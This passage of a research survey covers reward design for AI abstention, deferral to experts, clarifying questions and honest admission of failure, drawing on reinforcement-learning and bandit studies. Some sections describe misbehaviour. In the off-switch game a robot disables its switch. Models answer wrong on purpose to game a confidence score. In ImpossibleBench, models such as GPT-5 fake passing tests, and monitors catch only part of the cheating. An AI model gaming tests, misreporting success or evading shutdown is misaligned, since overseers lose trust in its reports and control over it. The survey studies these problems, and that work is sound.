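Without a penalty for wrongly declining, the model refused more than a third of the questions it should have tried to answer. With the full penalty, it refused only slightly more of them than before training. Removing the reward for explanations lowered the share of correct explanations only from 55% to 50%. Most of the model's skill at explaining came from worked examples it was trained on before reinforcement learning.

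Compared with the untrained model, the method preserves performance on answerable questions, as Liang and colleagues conclude. But when they left unanswerable questions out of the reinforcement learning, the model got 67.5% of the answerable ones right, about ten points more than when they included them. The method also needs labels identifying the unanswerable questions and a second model to check the explanations.

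### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

Che and colleagues propose taking abstention out of training. The model must answer every question and report its confidence that the answer is right. When people use the model, a separate program withholds any answer whose confidence is below a threshold. Training never rewards the model for abstaining, so the model can't learn to abstain for the reward.

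Training scores the report with the Brier score, here written as

1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model is right with probability q, its expected score is highest when c equals q, and the push on c is 2(q − c). This push doesn't vanish when the model becomes very unsure, because the model still answers and still gets a score. In Che and colleagues' simulations, models trained this way came close to the best achievable result, while models that could abstain during training ended up answering nothing.

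The score must still vary with confidence below the threshold. When Che and colleagues gave every report below the threshold the same score, the reported confidence drifted up to the threshold and stayed there.

Scoring confidence alone creates a new incentive to fail. A model that reports its chances accurately has an expected Brier score of

1 − q(1 − q).

This is 0.79 when the model is right 30% of the time, but 1 when its answer is certain to be wrong and it reports zero confidence. The model can therefore raise its score on a hard question by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. The incentive applies whenever q is below one half, so it affects the questions on which the model most needs to improve.

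A separate reward for correctness, with weight α, removes the incentive if it is large enough. The expected score becomes

αq + 1 − q(1 − q).

| Chance of being right | Confidence score alone (α = 0) | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 1.81 | 2.71 |

At the same reported confidence c, a right answer scores α − 1 + 2c more than a wrong one. If α is 1, the difference falls to zero as c does, so a model that was always wrong and always reported zero confidence would have no incentive to change. If α is above 1, right answers score higher than wrong ones at every confidence level.

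Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already trained models with α equal to 1. They prove that the best policy is then to give the answer most likely to be right and report the true probability that it is right. This is consistent with Che and colleagues' warning, which is about where training could get stuck, not which policy is best. A model that already gets a fair share of questions right starts well away from that point.

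Damani and colleagues also show that the choice of scoring rule matters. The logarithmic score, another common way to reward accurate confidence, has no lower limit. With α at 1, a model with a 10% chance of being right would have an expected reward of −0.23, while a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence would earn 0.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that required facts from several paragraphs, and they removed some of those paragraphs. The model got 62.1% right, compared with 63.0% after training that scored answers only as right or wrong. The average gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy was 3 percentage points instead of 37. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 21 points instead of 46. A gap of 21 points is still large, so a program that withheld answers below a stated confidence of 75% could let through many that were much less reliable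 than that.

Che and colleagues used a weight of 2 on the same kind of question mix that had caused the collapse. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The single run with Qwen2.5-7B ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. They used a small added component to read the confidence from the model's internal activations, so these results don't show that confidence stated in words would work as well. Damani and colleagues had the model state its confidence in words, but they measured how accurate that confidence was and did not use it to withhold answers.

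The designer can change the threshold at any time without retraining, for example to 90% for medical questions and 50% for a quiz. But the model has to work out an answer to every question, even when its answer will be withheld. If long attempts are expensive, the designer may still want the model to learn when to stop, which would require one of the methods that reward abstention directly.

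## Pricing deferral to a human or another expert

When a model declines a question, somebody else may have to answer it. Whether the model should decline then depends on how likely it is to be right, how likely that person is to be right, and what their time costs. Researchers call the problem of training a model to make this choice "learning to defer".

### The deferral rule

Suppose a model loses 1 for each mistake when it decides a case itself. When it defers, it loses 1 if the expert makes a mistake, plus a fixed deferral cost, c. If m is the model's expected loss on a case and h is the expert's, the model expects to lose m by deciding and h + c by deferring. It should therefore defer when

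m > h + c.

This scoring gives the model credit for the expert's result. The insurance program in the first section had no such credit, so it kept claims that a clerk would have decided better. Suppose it now handles three types of claim:

| Type of claim | Share of claims | Program's error rate | Clerk's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 60% | 2% | 5% |
| Ordinary | 30% | 10% | 6% |
| Hard | 10% | 70% | 5% |

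If the program decided everything, it would make 11.2 mistakes per 100 claims. With the deferral rule, the result depends on the cost:

| Deferral cost | Claims the program passes on | Coverage | Mistakes per 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Hard | 90% | 4.7 |
| 0 | Ordinary and hard | 60% | 3.5 |
| −0.1 | All | 0% | 5.3 |

A negative cost is a reward for deferring. At −0.1, the program passes even the simple claims to the clerk, who gets them wrong more than twice as often as the program does. The company ends up with more mistakes than at a cost of 0.1, and the clerk has ten times as much work. The program's score doesn't reflect this, because its total loss per 100 claims falls from 3.5 when deferral is free to 5.3 − 10 = −4.7.

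The deferral cost, c, should be the value of the expert's time divided by the cost of a mistake. If a review costs £3 and a mistake costs £100, c should be 0.03, and the program should pass the ordinary and hard claims to the expert.

A fixed reward for deferring would only set an answer threshold, like the ones for abstention, and would ignore how good the expert is. If the program earned 1 for a right decision, 0 for a wrong one and 0.95 for any claim it passed on, it would pass on every claim it had more than a 5% chance of getting wrong, even if the clerk was guessing.

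### When deferral is too cheap

In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) measured how coverage responds to the deferral cost. Their model first predicts simple features, such as "red" or "round", and then uses them to predict a label, such as "apple". It can defer at either stage.

On synthetic data with an expert who was always right, the model deferred every final label when the penalty for deferring was below 0.05. It chose about 30% of final labels itself at a penalty of 0.05 and 83% at 0.15. A version that predicted labels directly, without the features, chose only 6% and 55% at the same penalties. These figures count final labels only, so the expert may still have supplied some of the features behind a label the model chose itself.

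Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues describe the model's deferral of every case as relying too much on the human, but the model was following the deferral rule. A perfect expert has an expected loss of zero, so the model should defer whenever its own chance of a mistake is above the cost of deferring. A model with a 10% chance of being wrong should defer at a cost of 0.05 and decide for itself at 0.15.

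The training formula works the same way. On each example, it raises the probability of the right label, and if the expert was also right, it raises the probability of deferring, with a weight of 1 − c. When the expert is always right, every example strengthens deferral. If the deferral cost c is also zero, the formula favors deferring unless the model is certain of the label.

Coverage also depends on how good the expert is, so a deferral cost that suits one expert can be far too low or too high for another. On bird photographs, again with an expert who always knew the final label, coverage was close to zero at costs up to 0.05, then 75% at 0.10 and 89% at 0.50. On everyday images labelled by real people, who make mistakes, coverage was 82% even at a cost of zero, and the combined system got 98% right. Raising the cost to 0.5 reduced accuracy to 83%.

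A designer who can't put a price on the expert's time can set a budget instead. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, prove that the best policy consults the expert on the cases where this reduces the expected loss most, with a cut-off that keeps the total within the budget. In the insurance example, a budget of 10% would cover exactly the hard claims. The cut-off can't fall below zero, so the model leaves spare budget unused if consulting the expert would increase the expected loss. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025) keeps to a budget by searching for the charge per request that holds the number of requests below a limit.

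### Deferring without a payment

An agent may also defer because it expects the human to know something it doesn't. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a robot that wants whatever the human wants but isn't sure what that is. It has a plan worth U to the human, where U may be negative, and it has three options:

- carry out the plan at once, which is worth U
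- propose the plan and wait, so that the human can allow it or switch the robot off
- switch itself off, which is worth 0

A rational human allows the plan if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative. By waiting, the robot gets the benefit of good plans and avoids the harm of bad ones. Suppose a good plan is worth 10 and a bad one −20. The robot's expected results are:

| Chance that the plan is good | Acts at once | Waits, human always right | Waits, human wrong 10% of the time |
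|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 |

If the human is always right and deferring is free, the robot never does worse by deferring. But its gain from deferring falls from 4 to 1 to 0.2 as it grows more confident, and reaches zero when it is certain. If the human is wrong 10% of the time, the robot should defer when it is 80% sure, but it does slightly better by acting at once when it is 95% sure. Any cost of deferring makes it less attractive. When the robot is 95% sure, deferring even to a perfect human isn't worthwhile if the human's time costs more than 1.

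Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is

σ²R − |μ|C.

Here R measures how strongly the human's approval responds to the plan's value, and C is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. If the switch worked at random, R would be zero and the robot would gain nothing by waiting. Similarly, a robot car driving a toddler to preschool would gain little by waiting, because it already knows roughly what it should do and would learn very little from the toddler's use of an off switch.

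In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot was most useful to the human when its uncertainty matched the evidence. When it was more uncertain than that, it deferred more readily but was less useful, and the loss in usefulness was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

The incentive also depends on the human being the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. If the robot could learn this another way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself. The incentive can also disappear if the robot is wrong about what people might value, as with Carey's faulty machines described earlier. The off-switch game therefore gives designers a reason to build well-calibrated agents, but the incentive is not a reliable safeguard when the goal is badly specified.

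### Asking a question instead of handing over

Handing over a whole decision can waste the agent's information. In an example from Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, a medical system has a patient's vital signs and a doctor knows the patient's history. There are four possible diagnoses, and each piece of information narrows these to two. The system and the doctor are each right half the time, so no rule for choosing between them can do better than 50%. If the system asks the doctor for the history and combines it with the vital signs, it is always right.

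The price of a question affects how long an agent should look for the answer itself. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled agents that work for one busy person. An agent lacks a detail, such as the longest acceptable delivery time, which may be in old records. In their example, the chance that the records contain it is 60%, and if they do, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. A search costs 0.1, each period of delay costs 1 and each answer from the person costs 1. The person is available half of the time. The agent also pays a fee for interrupting them with a question, and the best policy depends on this fee:

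| Fee for submitting a question | Failed searches before the agent asks |
|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 60 | 6 |

After five failed searches, the next one has only about a 2% chance of success. If the fee for asking a person is 60, the agent still searches again, because success would save the whole fee. At a low fee, it asks immediately, keeps searching while the person is busy, and withdraws the question if it finds the answer first.

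A good policy sometimes asks more questions than a worse one. An agent with other work to do can benefit from asking early, since it can do that work while it waits. In one of the paper's examples, adding a single period of such work raised the chance that the person would have to answer from 50% to 75%, although the agent minimized total cost in both cases. In another, letting the agent withdraw questions raised the chance of an answer by the same amount but lowered the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55. A designer who judged these agents by how seldom they interrupted people would therefore choose the worse policy.

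The right fee also depends on which other tasks are waiting for the person's help. Suppose the person is available half of the time and two stalled tasks lose 4 and 1 per period. The person should first help the task that loses 4, so the other waits two extra periods on average and loses 2 more. Agents that ignore such delays tend to ask too often and search too little. Wang and colleagues tested a policy that accounts for the delay between every pair of tasks. Over 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its losses were on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible.

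*PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied household robots that help ten simulated people in five simulated homes over several days. Before each action, a robot could ask what the person was trying to do or what help they needed. A language model prompted with examples of when to ask was accurate but asked more than any other version. A version trained by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for each question, was also among the most accurate and asked less often. Nothing rewarded the prompted model for asking, so its needless questions came from the prompt.

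He et al. compare robots by dividing accuracy by 1 plus the number of questions per step. A robot that is right 60% of the time without asking scores 0.6, and so does one that is right 90% of the time and asks at every other step. The measure penalizes each question in proportion to the robot's current score. At a score of 0.6, an extra question improves the score only if it adds more than 0.6 of a correct step on average. A robot with a higher score has to gain more from each question, but the person being interrupted might not judge questions that way.

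### Rewarding the result

The simplest way to train an agent to ask well is to reward the final answer and subtract a small penalty for each question. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) used this method to train a shopping assistant to work out which item a customer means. The assistant received 1 for naming the right item and −1 for naming a wrong one. It lost 0.1 for each question and could ask at most three.

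Before training, Qwen2.5-7B would have earned more by never asking questions. It asked questions on 52% of the requests that needed none, but on only 26% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers to add an item to the cart or to help with something else.

The researchers first trained the model to imitate a program that always knew which question to ask next, and this alone brought the average reward to 0.938. Further training with GRPO did not improve on it. In one of five runs, the model stopped asking second questions, and when a request needed at least two, it answered after only one 84% of the time. The rewards favored asking, since with two items left, a guess has an expected reward of 0, while a question that settles the matter brings 0.9. But GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, so it can't distinguish a useful question from a useless one in the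 same conversation.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy did better by freezing the language model and training only a small component that chooses between asking and answering. All five runs reached a reward of 0.940, and the component learned to ask as long as more than one item fitted the description. This was fairly easy to learn because the model was given a list of possible items, which had only one entry whenever the request was clear.

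Rewarding each question with 0.1 instead of charging 0.1 for it would have the same effect as a negative deferral cost. On a clear request, the best policy would then be to ask all three permitted questions before answering, because this would earn 1.3 instead of 1.

I found no reinforcement-learning study in which a model learned to ask needless questions to collect a flat bonus like this. That is only weak evidence that it wouldn't happen, because researchers seem to avoid such bonuses. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) bases the reward for a question on how many of the missing details it targets. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) takes into account how helpful the questions are and how many the model needs. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained to ask relevant questions that users can answer. The model matched GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions.

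### Rewarding the act of asking

The closest test of a bonus for asking comes from Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions about financial tables, of which about 16% were ambiguous. For example, a customer might ask for a figure without saying which year. The basic reward was the overlap between the model's answer and the right one, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then added one or both of these rewards:

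- **An asking bonus.** On an ambiguous question, the model gained 0.3 for asking and lost 0.3 for not asking. On a clear question, it lost 0.3 for asking and otherwise got nothing.
- **An information reward.** A frozen copy of the model estimated how likely the right answer was with and without the user's reply. The more the reply helped, the more the question earned.

| Added reward | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | Answer score |
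|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Information reward | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Asking bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

When only the answer was rewarded, the model learned very little about asking. It never asked at the start of reinforcement learning, so it had few chances to learn that asking helped. Similarly, the models that almost never abstained could not learn to abstain. The information reward has the same weakness, since a model earns it only after asking. The bonus got the model to ask, while the information reward made its questions more useful.

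The bonus also brought more needless questions, even though the model lost reward for them. With both rewards, it asked for clarification on about 36 of every 100 questions, and about 22 of those were clear. The scoring partly explains this. If a question has a chance r of being ambiguous, the bonus favours asking when

0.3r − 0.3(1 − r) > −0.3r,

which simplifies to r > 1/3. A model that can't tell clear questions from ambiguous ones reliably should therefore ask about many that turn out to be clear. This is a reasonable response to uncertainty, not necessarily payment seeking. The information reward may add to it, because a helpful reply to a clear question can offset some of the loss.

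The threshold of one third doesn't depend on the size of the bonus, and a larger bonus did not steadily increase needless questions. The model asked about 17.5% of clear questions with a bonus of 0.1, 26.0% with 0.3 and 18.8% with 0.5. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the differences may be partly due to chance. With the same method, another model, Gemma-2-9B, asked about 81% of ambiguous questions and only 3% of clear ones, which suggests that the results depend heavily on how well the model recognizes ambiguity.

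Li and colleagues needed labels showing which questions were ambiguous. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) instead hides three to five essential details in each programming or database task and lets the agent ask for them. Its score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of hidden details the agent uncovers and the share of its questions that are relevant. An agent that uncovered four of five details by asking 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, would score 14.5%.

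Leading models from early 2026 had trouble asking for missing details. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the details, but only 39% when it had to ask for them. It uncovered 61% of the hidden details, and 54% of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.3-Codex uncovered only 14%. When Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on a reward based on Ask-F1, it asked better questions and solved more tasks.

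Ask-F1 penalizes irrelevant questions, but its definition seems to let an agent earn credit by repeating relevant ones. Suppose an agent asks six questions, and three of them each uncover a different one of five details. Its score is about 0.55. If it then asks six reworded versions of the successful questions, nine of its twelve questions are relevant and the score rises to 0.67, although it has learned nothing new. A designer who trains on this score should count each detail only once or charge for every question.

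Rewarding only the result avoids these loopholes, because a question earns nothing unless it improves the answer by more than the charge for asking. This worked for the shopping assistant, which already knew how to ask questions when reinforcement learning began. A model that never asks questions first needs worked examples, or a bonus for asking only when a question is warranted. Once it asks often enough to learn from the results, the designer could phase out the bonus and keep only the charge.

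## What bandit studies show about paying and abstaining

Designers often set a payment or charge before anyone knows how good the agent or the expert is, so the agent has to learn this while the payment is already in force. Bandit problems are simple enough that researchers can prove how much reward the agent loses while learning.

They measure this loss as regret, the reward the agent gives up compared with always making the best fixed choice. Suppose 5% of readers click on one advertisement and 3% on another. A program that shows the worse one 200 times before settling on the better one has an expected regret of 4 clicks. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Regret proportional to log T is especially good because it only doubles between a thousand rounds and a million.

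In a bandit problem, an agent's choices don't affect the situations it meets later. Bandit studies can show whether a payment is the right size for a single choice, but not whether an agent would take several steps to bring about a paid event, such as a robot walking over to its own stop button.

### Abstaining at a fixed price

In *Asymptotically and Minimax Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Abstention*, Yang, Jin and Tan (2024) studied an agent that picks one of several options, called arms, and decides whether to accept that arm's random reward or abstain. In one version, abstaining adds a fixed amount, c, to the agent's regret. In another, it brings a fixed reward. In both versions, an agent that abstains still sees the reward it would have received, much as researchers who insure a risky trial still learn its outcome.

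Let Δ be the difference between the average rewards of the best arm and a worse one. When each reward has a standard deviation of 1, the agent has to try the worse arm about 2 log T/Δ² times to rule it out. Each try normally costs Δ, but an agent that can abstain pays c if that is less. The worse arm therefore adds about

2 × min(Δ, c)/Δ² × log T

to the regret. Yang and colleagues prove that their algorithm achieves this in the long run, and that no algorithm that does well on every such problem can do better.

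One of their simulations had seven arms, with an average reward of 1 for the best and 0.7 for the others. With c at 0.1, the formula gives a regret of about 13 log T, compared with 40 log T without abstention. Over 2,000 simulated runs, their algorithm clearly beat one that could not abstain.

The algorithm also guards against the worst case by abstaining in every round if the penalty for abstaining, c, is below √(K/T), where K is the number of arms and T is the number of rounds. With seven arms and 10,000 rounds, this threshold is about 0.026.

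### When abstaining hides the result

Many agents learn less than this when they abstain. For example, a language model that declines a training question doesn't find out whether its answer would have been right.

Suppose arm A pays 1 in 40% of rounds and arm B pays 1 in 80%, and both otherwise pay nothing. The learner tries each arm five times, then always takes the option with the highest average so far. Abstaining brings a known reward but no information about the arms. If that reward is 0.7, there is a 24% chance that both arms average less than 0.7 over their first five tries. The learner then abstains in every later round and never discovers that B pays 0.8 on average. If the abstention reward is 0.3, the chance of getting stuck this way is only 0.2%.

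A learner that treated uncertain arms optimistically would go back to B and should eventually settle on it. But if the abstention reward is 0.9, abstaining really is the best choice, and the learner has no reason to work out which arm is better. Yang and colleagues point out that the same is true in their model whenever the abstention reward is at least as high as the best arm's average.

The learner then has zero regret, even if its user gets nothing from an abstention and would have gained 0.8 per round from B. Regret measures how far the learner falls short of the best choice under the score it was given, so low regret doesn't show that the designer chose a sensible payment.

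Assuming the best about uncertain options can also fail. *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner that chooses among rules, each of which either predicts a label or abstains for a penalty c. The learner sees the true label only when it predicts, and it can then score every rule. When it abstains, it can score only the rules that also abstained.

Suppose half of the questions are short and half are long, and a wrong answer carries a loss of 1. A cautious rule gets 10% of the short questions wrong and abstains on the long ones at a loss of 0.25 each, so it loses an average of 0.175 per question. A bold rule gets 30% of the short questions wrong but every long one right, so it loses an average of 0.15. If the learner starts with short questions, the cautious rule looks better. The learner then abstains on long questions too, so it never sees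 that the bold rule gets them right. Each further short question makes the learner more certain of its mistaken estimate of the bold rule's loss. It therefore keeps losing an extra 0.025 per question indefinitely.

Cortes and colleagues prove that a standard algorithm can fail in this way. Their remedy shares a result between two rules only when the rules seldom differ about when to abstain. It also counts a hidden result as a success, which makes the learner more likely to try the rule. In experiments on ten datasets, the remedy had lower regret than two alternatives, and the learner always abstained on a smaller share of cases as c rose from 0.1 to 0.3.

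### When a mistake cannot be undone

Trying every option is a poor way to learn if one mistake could be fatal. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can abstain for a reward of 0 or act for a reward of at most 1, with no limit on its losses. The agent's only information is that acting is worthwhile in familiar situations and that similar situations bring similar rewards.

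An agent that always acts in the first round can provably have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret shrinks to zero, because the agent has no safe way to find out where acting would help.

Their own algorithm acts only within a certain distance of familiar situations and stops acting wherever results show that acting does harm. Its average regret shrinks to zero for any fixed distribution of situations, although slowly when many features describe each one. It always abstains beyond that distance, so a high abstention rate doesn't by itself show that a designer has overpaid an agent for abstaining.

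An agent can learn more safely if it can ask for help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) gave an agent a mentor who shows what they would do in the current situation. The agent tries to maximize its chance of avoiding catastrophe across all rounds. This is demanding, since an agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

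They prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. If the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn and advice carries over between similar situations, the agent can do better by asking whenever the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is considering. As T grows, both the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of rounds in which it asks approach zero.

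The share of rounds with questions may fall very slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound allows questions in 10% of a million rounds if one feature describes each situation, and in 72% if ten features do.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result beyond bandits to problems where an action can permanently change what happens next. Under similar assumptions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the agent asks for help less and less often. Neither proof uses a payment or charge for asking, so the agent has no payment to seek. Both treat the number of questions as a separate target.

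### Learning whether an expert is worth the fee

An agent that pays for advice also has to learn what the advice is worth. Standard training for deferral queries every expert on every example, which is expensive when the experts are people or large models. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes picking one expert at random for each example and then deciding whether to consult them. The chance of consulting that expert is higher when the remaining candidate rules for deferring differ more in how they treat the expert.

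The paper proves that the number of consultations grows roughly as √T or more slowly if one candidate rule fits perfectly and some other conditions hold. In its experiments, the method matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the consultations. The paper also argues that deferral doesn't fit the bandit model well, because asking an expert has an immediate cost but also provides information that improves later decisions.

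Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, consider an agent that can correct an expert's answer before using it. Suppose a weather forecaster's predictions are 3 degrees too warm on average, with an average squared error of 10. Subtracting 3 degrees would reduce that error to 1. If the agent's own squared error is 5 and each forecast has a fee of 2, the uncorrected forecast isn't worth buying, because its error and fee total 12, but the corrected one is, because they total 3. An agent that judges the forecaster by the first few forecasts may stop buying before it has learned the correction.

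Their algorithm can't measure how much of the early error comes from its own unfinished corrections, so it uses an upper limit on the total error they could add. They prove that, under certain assumptions, its regret grows no faster than about √T log T. On four data streams, its total cost, including fees, was lower than that of seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged. An agent that asks too seldom may therefore need more practice using the answers rather than a lower deferral cost.

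### Paying people to try what looks worse

Paid exploration is the closest that bandit research comes to a compensatory reward. A shopping site wants customers to try different products so that it can find the best one, but each customer prefers the product with the highest rating so far. In Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Incentivized Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandits under Reward Drift*, the site pays a customer who follows its recommendation

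(the highest average rating) − (the recommended product's average rating).

If the favourite has an average of 0.8 and the recommended product 0.6, the payment is 0.2. This is an indifference payment for a single choice because it equals what the customer expects to give up.

The payments can also distort what the site learns, because customers who receive a discount tend to give higher ratings. Liu and colleagues call this reward drift. They assume that the rating rises by at most l times the payment, and that neither the site nor other customers can tell how much of a rating is drift.

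For three common algorithms, total payments and regret both provably grow only in proportion to log T, where T is the number of rounds. One of these algorithms, UCB, adds a bonus of √(2 log t/n) to the average rating of a product that customers have tried n times by round t. The site recommends a lower-rated product only if this bonus makes up for the difference in ratings, so the payment can't exceed the bonus. At round 10,000, the limit is 0.43 for a product that customers have tried 100 times and 0.14 for one they have tried 1,000 times.

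Drift fades for the same reason. If l is 1, the customer who received 0.2 might rate the 0.6 product at 0.8. That raises the product's average, so the next payment is smaller and the next rating drifts less. But compared with honest ratings, an l of 1 multiplies the main term in the bound on regret by four and doubles the main terms in the bound on payments.

The proof assumes that an unpaid customer gives an honest rating. If people went on rating a product generously after the discounts ended, a bad product could keep its inflated average.

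Payments also have to continue if the products' real value changes, because old ratings become misleading. A snow boot, for example, is worth more in winter. Chakraborty and Chen (2024), in *Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, prove that regret grows roughly as √T when values change suddenly a fixed number of times. Total payments grow roughly as the fourth root of T if the site averages only recent ratings, and as √T if it gradually gives old ratings less weight.

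### Pretending to need a larger payment

In these models of paid exploration, a customer chooses whatever looks best at the time, so nobody tries to obtain larger payments later. *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (2024) studies an agent that stays and learns from round to round. Apart from some exploration, this agent adds each arm's average reward so far to the payment on offer and takes the arm with the highest total, so it does not plan ahead for payments either.

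In *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards*, Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023) show what a more strategic agent could gain. In their model, the payer sees which option the agent chooses but not how much the agent values it, and has to infer that value from the agent's choices at different payments.

| Option | Worth to the payer | Real worth to the agent | Pretended worth |
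|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 9.5 |

Both sides do best with option 2, so an honest agent chooses it without payment and gets 4. If the agent behaves as though option 3 were worth 9.5 to it, the payer has to offer 5.5 to make option 2 equally attractive. This leaves the payer with 2.5, which is still better than the 2 it would get from option 3. The agent ends up with 9.5, including 5.5 for a choice it would have made without payment.

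Dogan and colleagues prove that an agent can profit from this kind of pretence, but note that to gain the most, it would need to know the payer's values and how the payer sets payments. An agent could exploit an indifference payment similarly. If a designer estimated the agent's continuation value from its choices, the agent could act as though its task were worth more than it is and receive too much for an interruption.

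This result remains theoretical. The paper simulates paying patients to take their statins, but its simulated patients follow their real preferences. None of these bandit studies shows a learner inflating its payment or causing an event in order to be paid, and most of their learners could not have done so. The closest finding is from Cortes and colleagues, whose learners abstain more often when the penalty for abstaining is lower.

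## Rewarding a model for admitting that it failed

The learners in bandit studies can't lie about a result, but a language model can. If it fails to repair a program, it can still report success. If the grader accepts that report, the model gets the same reward as for a real repair, whereas admitting the failure usually gets it no reward.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models fake success. The researchers took programming tasks from two established benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written description. In one task, the correct count was 2, but the altered test required 3. They told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong, so a model could pass only by cheating.

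GPT-5 passed 76% of the larger tasks when one expected value was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. In one case, it created a value that counted as equal to any text, to pass both contradictory tests. More capable models generally cheated more often.

### How much an admission should earn

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a task. Success earns 1, and attempting the task deducts 0.1 for computing time. A faked result gets past the grader 40% of the time, which also earns 1. The model can fake a result without trying, admit without trying that it can't do the task, or try first. If it tries and fails, it then fakes a result or admits that it failed, whichever earns more.

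| Reward for admitting | Fake at once | Admit at once | Try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | **0.42** (fakes if it fails) |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.45 | **0.46** (admits if it fails) |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | **0.60** | 0.58 (admits if it fails) |

When the reward for admitting failure is 0.2, the model tries the task but lies about its failures, while a reward of 0.6 makes it honest but it stops trying. Only a reward close to the middle value gets both effort and honesty.

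More generally, let F be the expected reward for faking, q the chance of success and c the cost of trying. The reward for admitting, a, has to satisfy

F < a < 1 − c/q.

The lower limit, 0.4 in this example, makes admitting failure better for the model than faking success. The upper limit, 0.5, is the same condition that determines whether a model gives up on a hard question when abstaining earns a reward.

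The upper limit on the reward depends on the model's chance of success at the task. If that chance were 80%, the upper limit would be 0.875, and a reward of 0.6 would do no harm. If it were only 15%, the upper limit would be 0.33, which is below the lower limit, so any reward large enough to stop the model from faking would also stop it from trying.

The designer can avoid this by penalizing the model when the grader catches a fake. If the penalty is 1, faking earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so admitting failure is better for the model even if it earns nothing. But the penalty needed depends on how often the grader catches fakes. When Zhong and colleagues used two Claude models to look for cheating, the monitors caught 86% to 89% of it on short programs but only 42% to 65% on larger projects. At a detection rate of 42%, the penalty would have to be more than about 1.4 times the reward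 for success for faking to lose reward on average.

### Training on tasks that nobody could complete

A designer can also reward admissions only on tasks that are known to be impossible. OpenAI did this for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's training and safety tests, developers gave it tasks that were partly or entirely infeasible and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it couldn't complete them. They used three kinds of obstacle:

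- programming tasks that were far too large, or that needed a network or hardware the model didn't have
- questions that required a tool, such as a web browser, which the developers had disabled or made return errors
- requests with something essential missing, such as a question about an absent image

OpenAI then compared the model with its predecessor, o3. A response counted as deceptive if it misrepresented what the model had done or what it had concluded in its reasoning.

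| Test | Deceptive responses, o3 | Deceptive responses, gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks with obstacles | 47% | 17% |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about missing images | 87% | 9% |

Deception was also less common in a set of conversations chosen to resemble real traffic. A monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. On OpenAI's own test data, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct.

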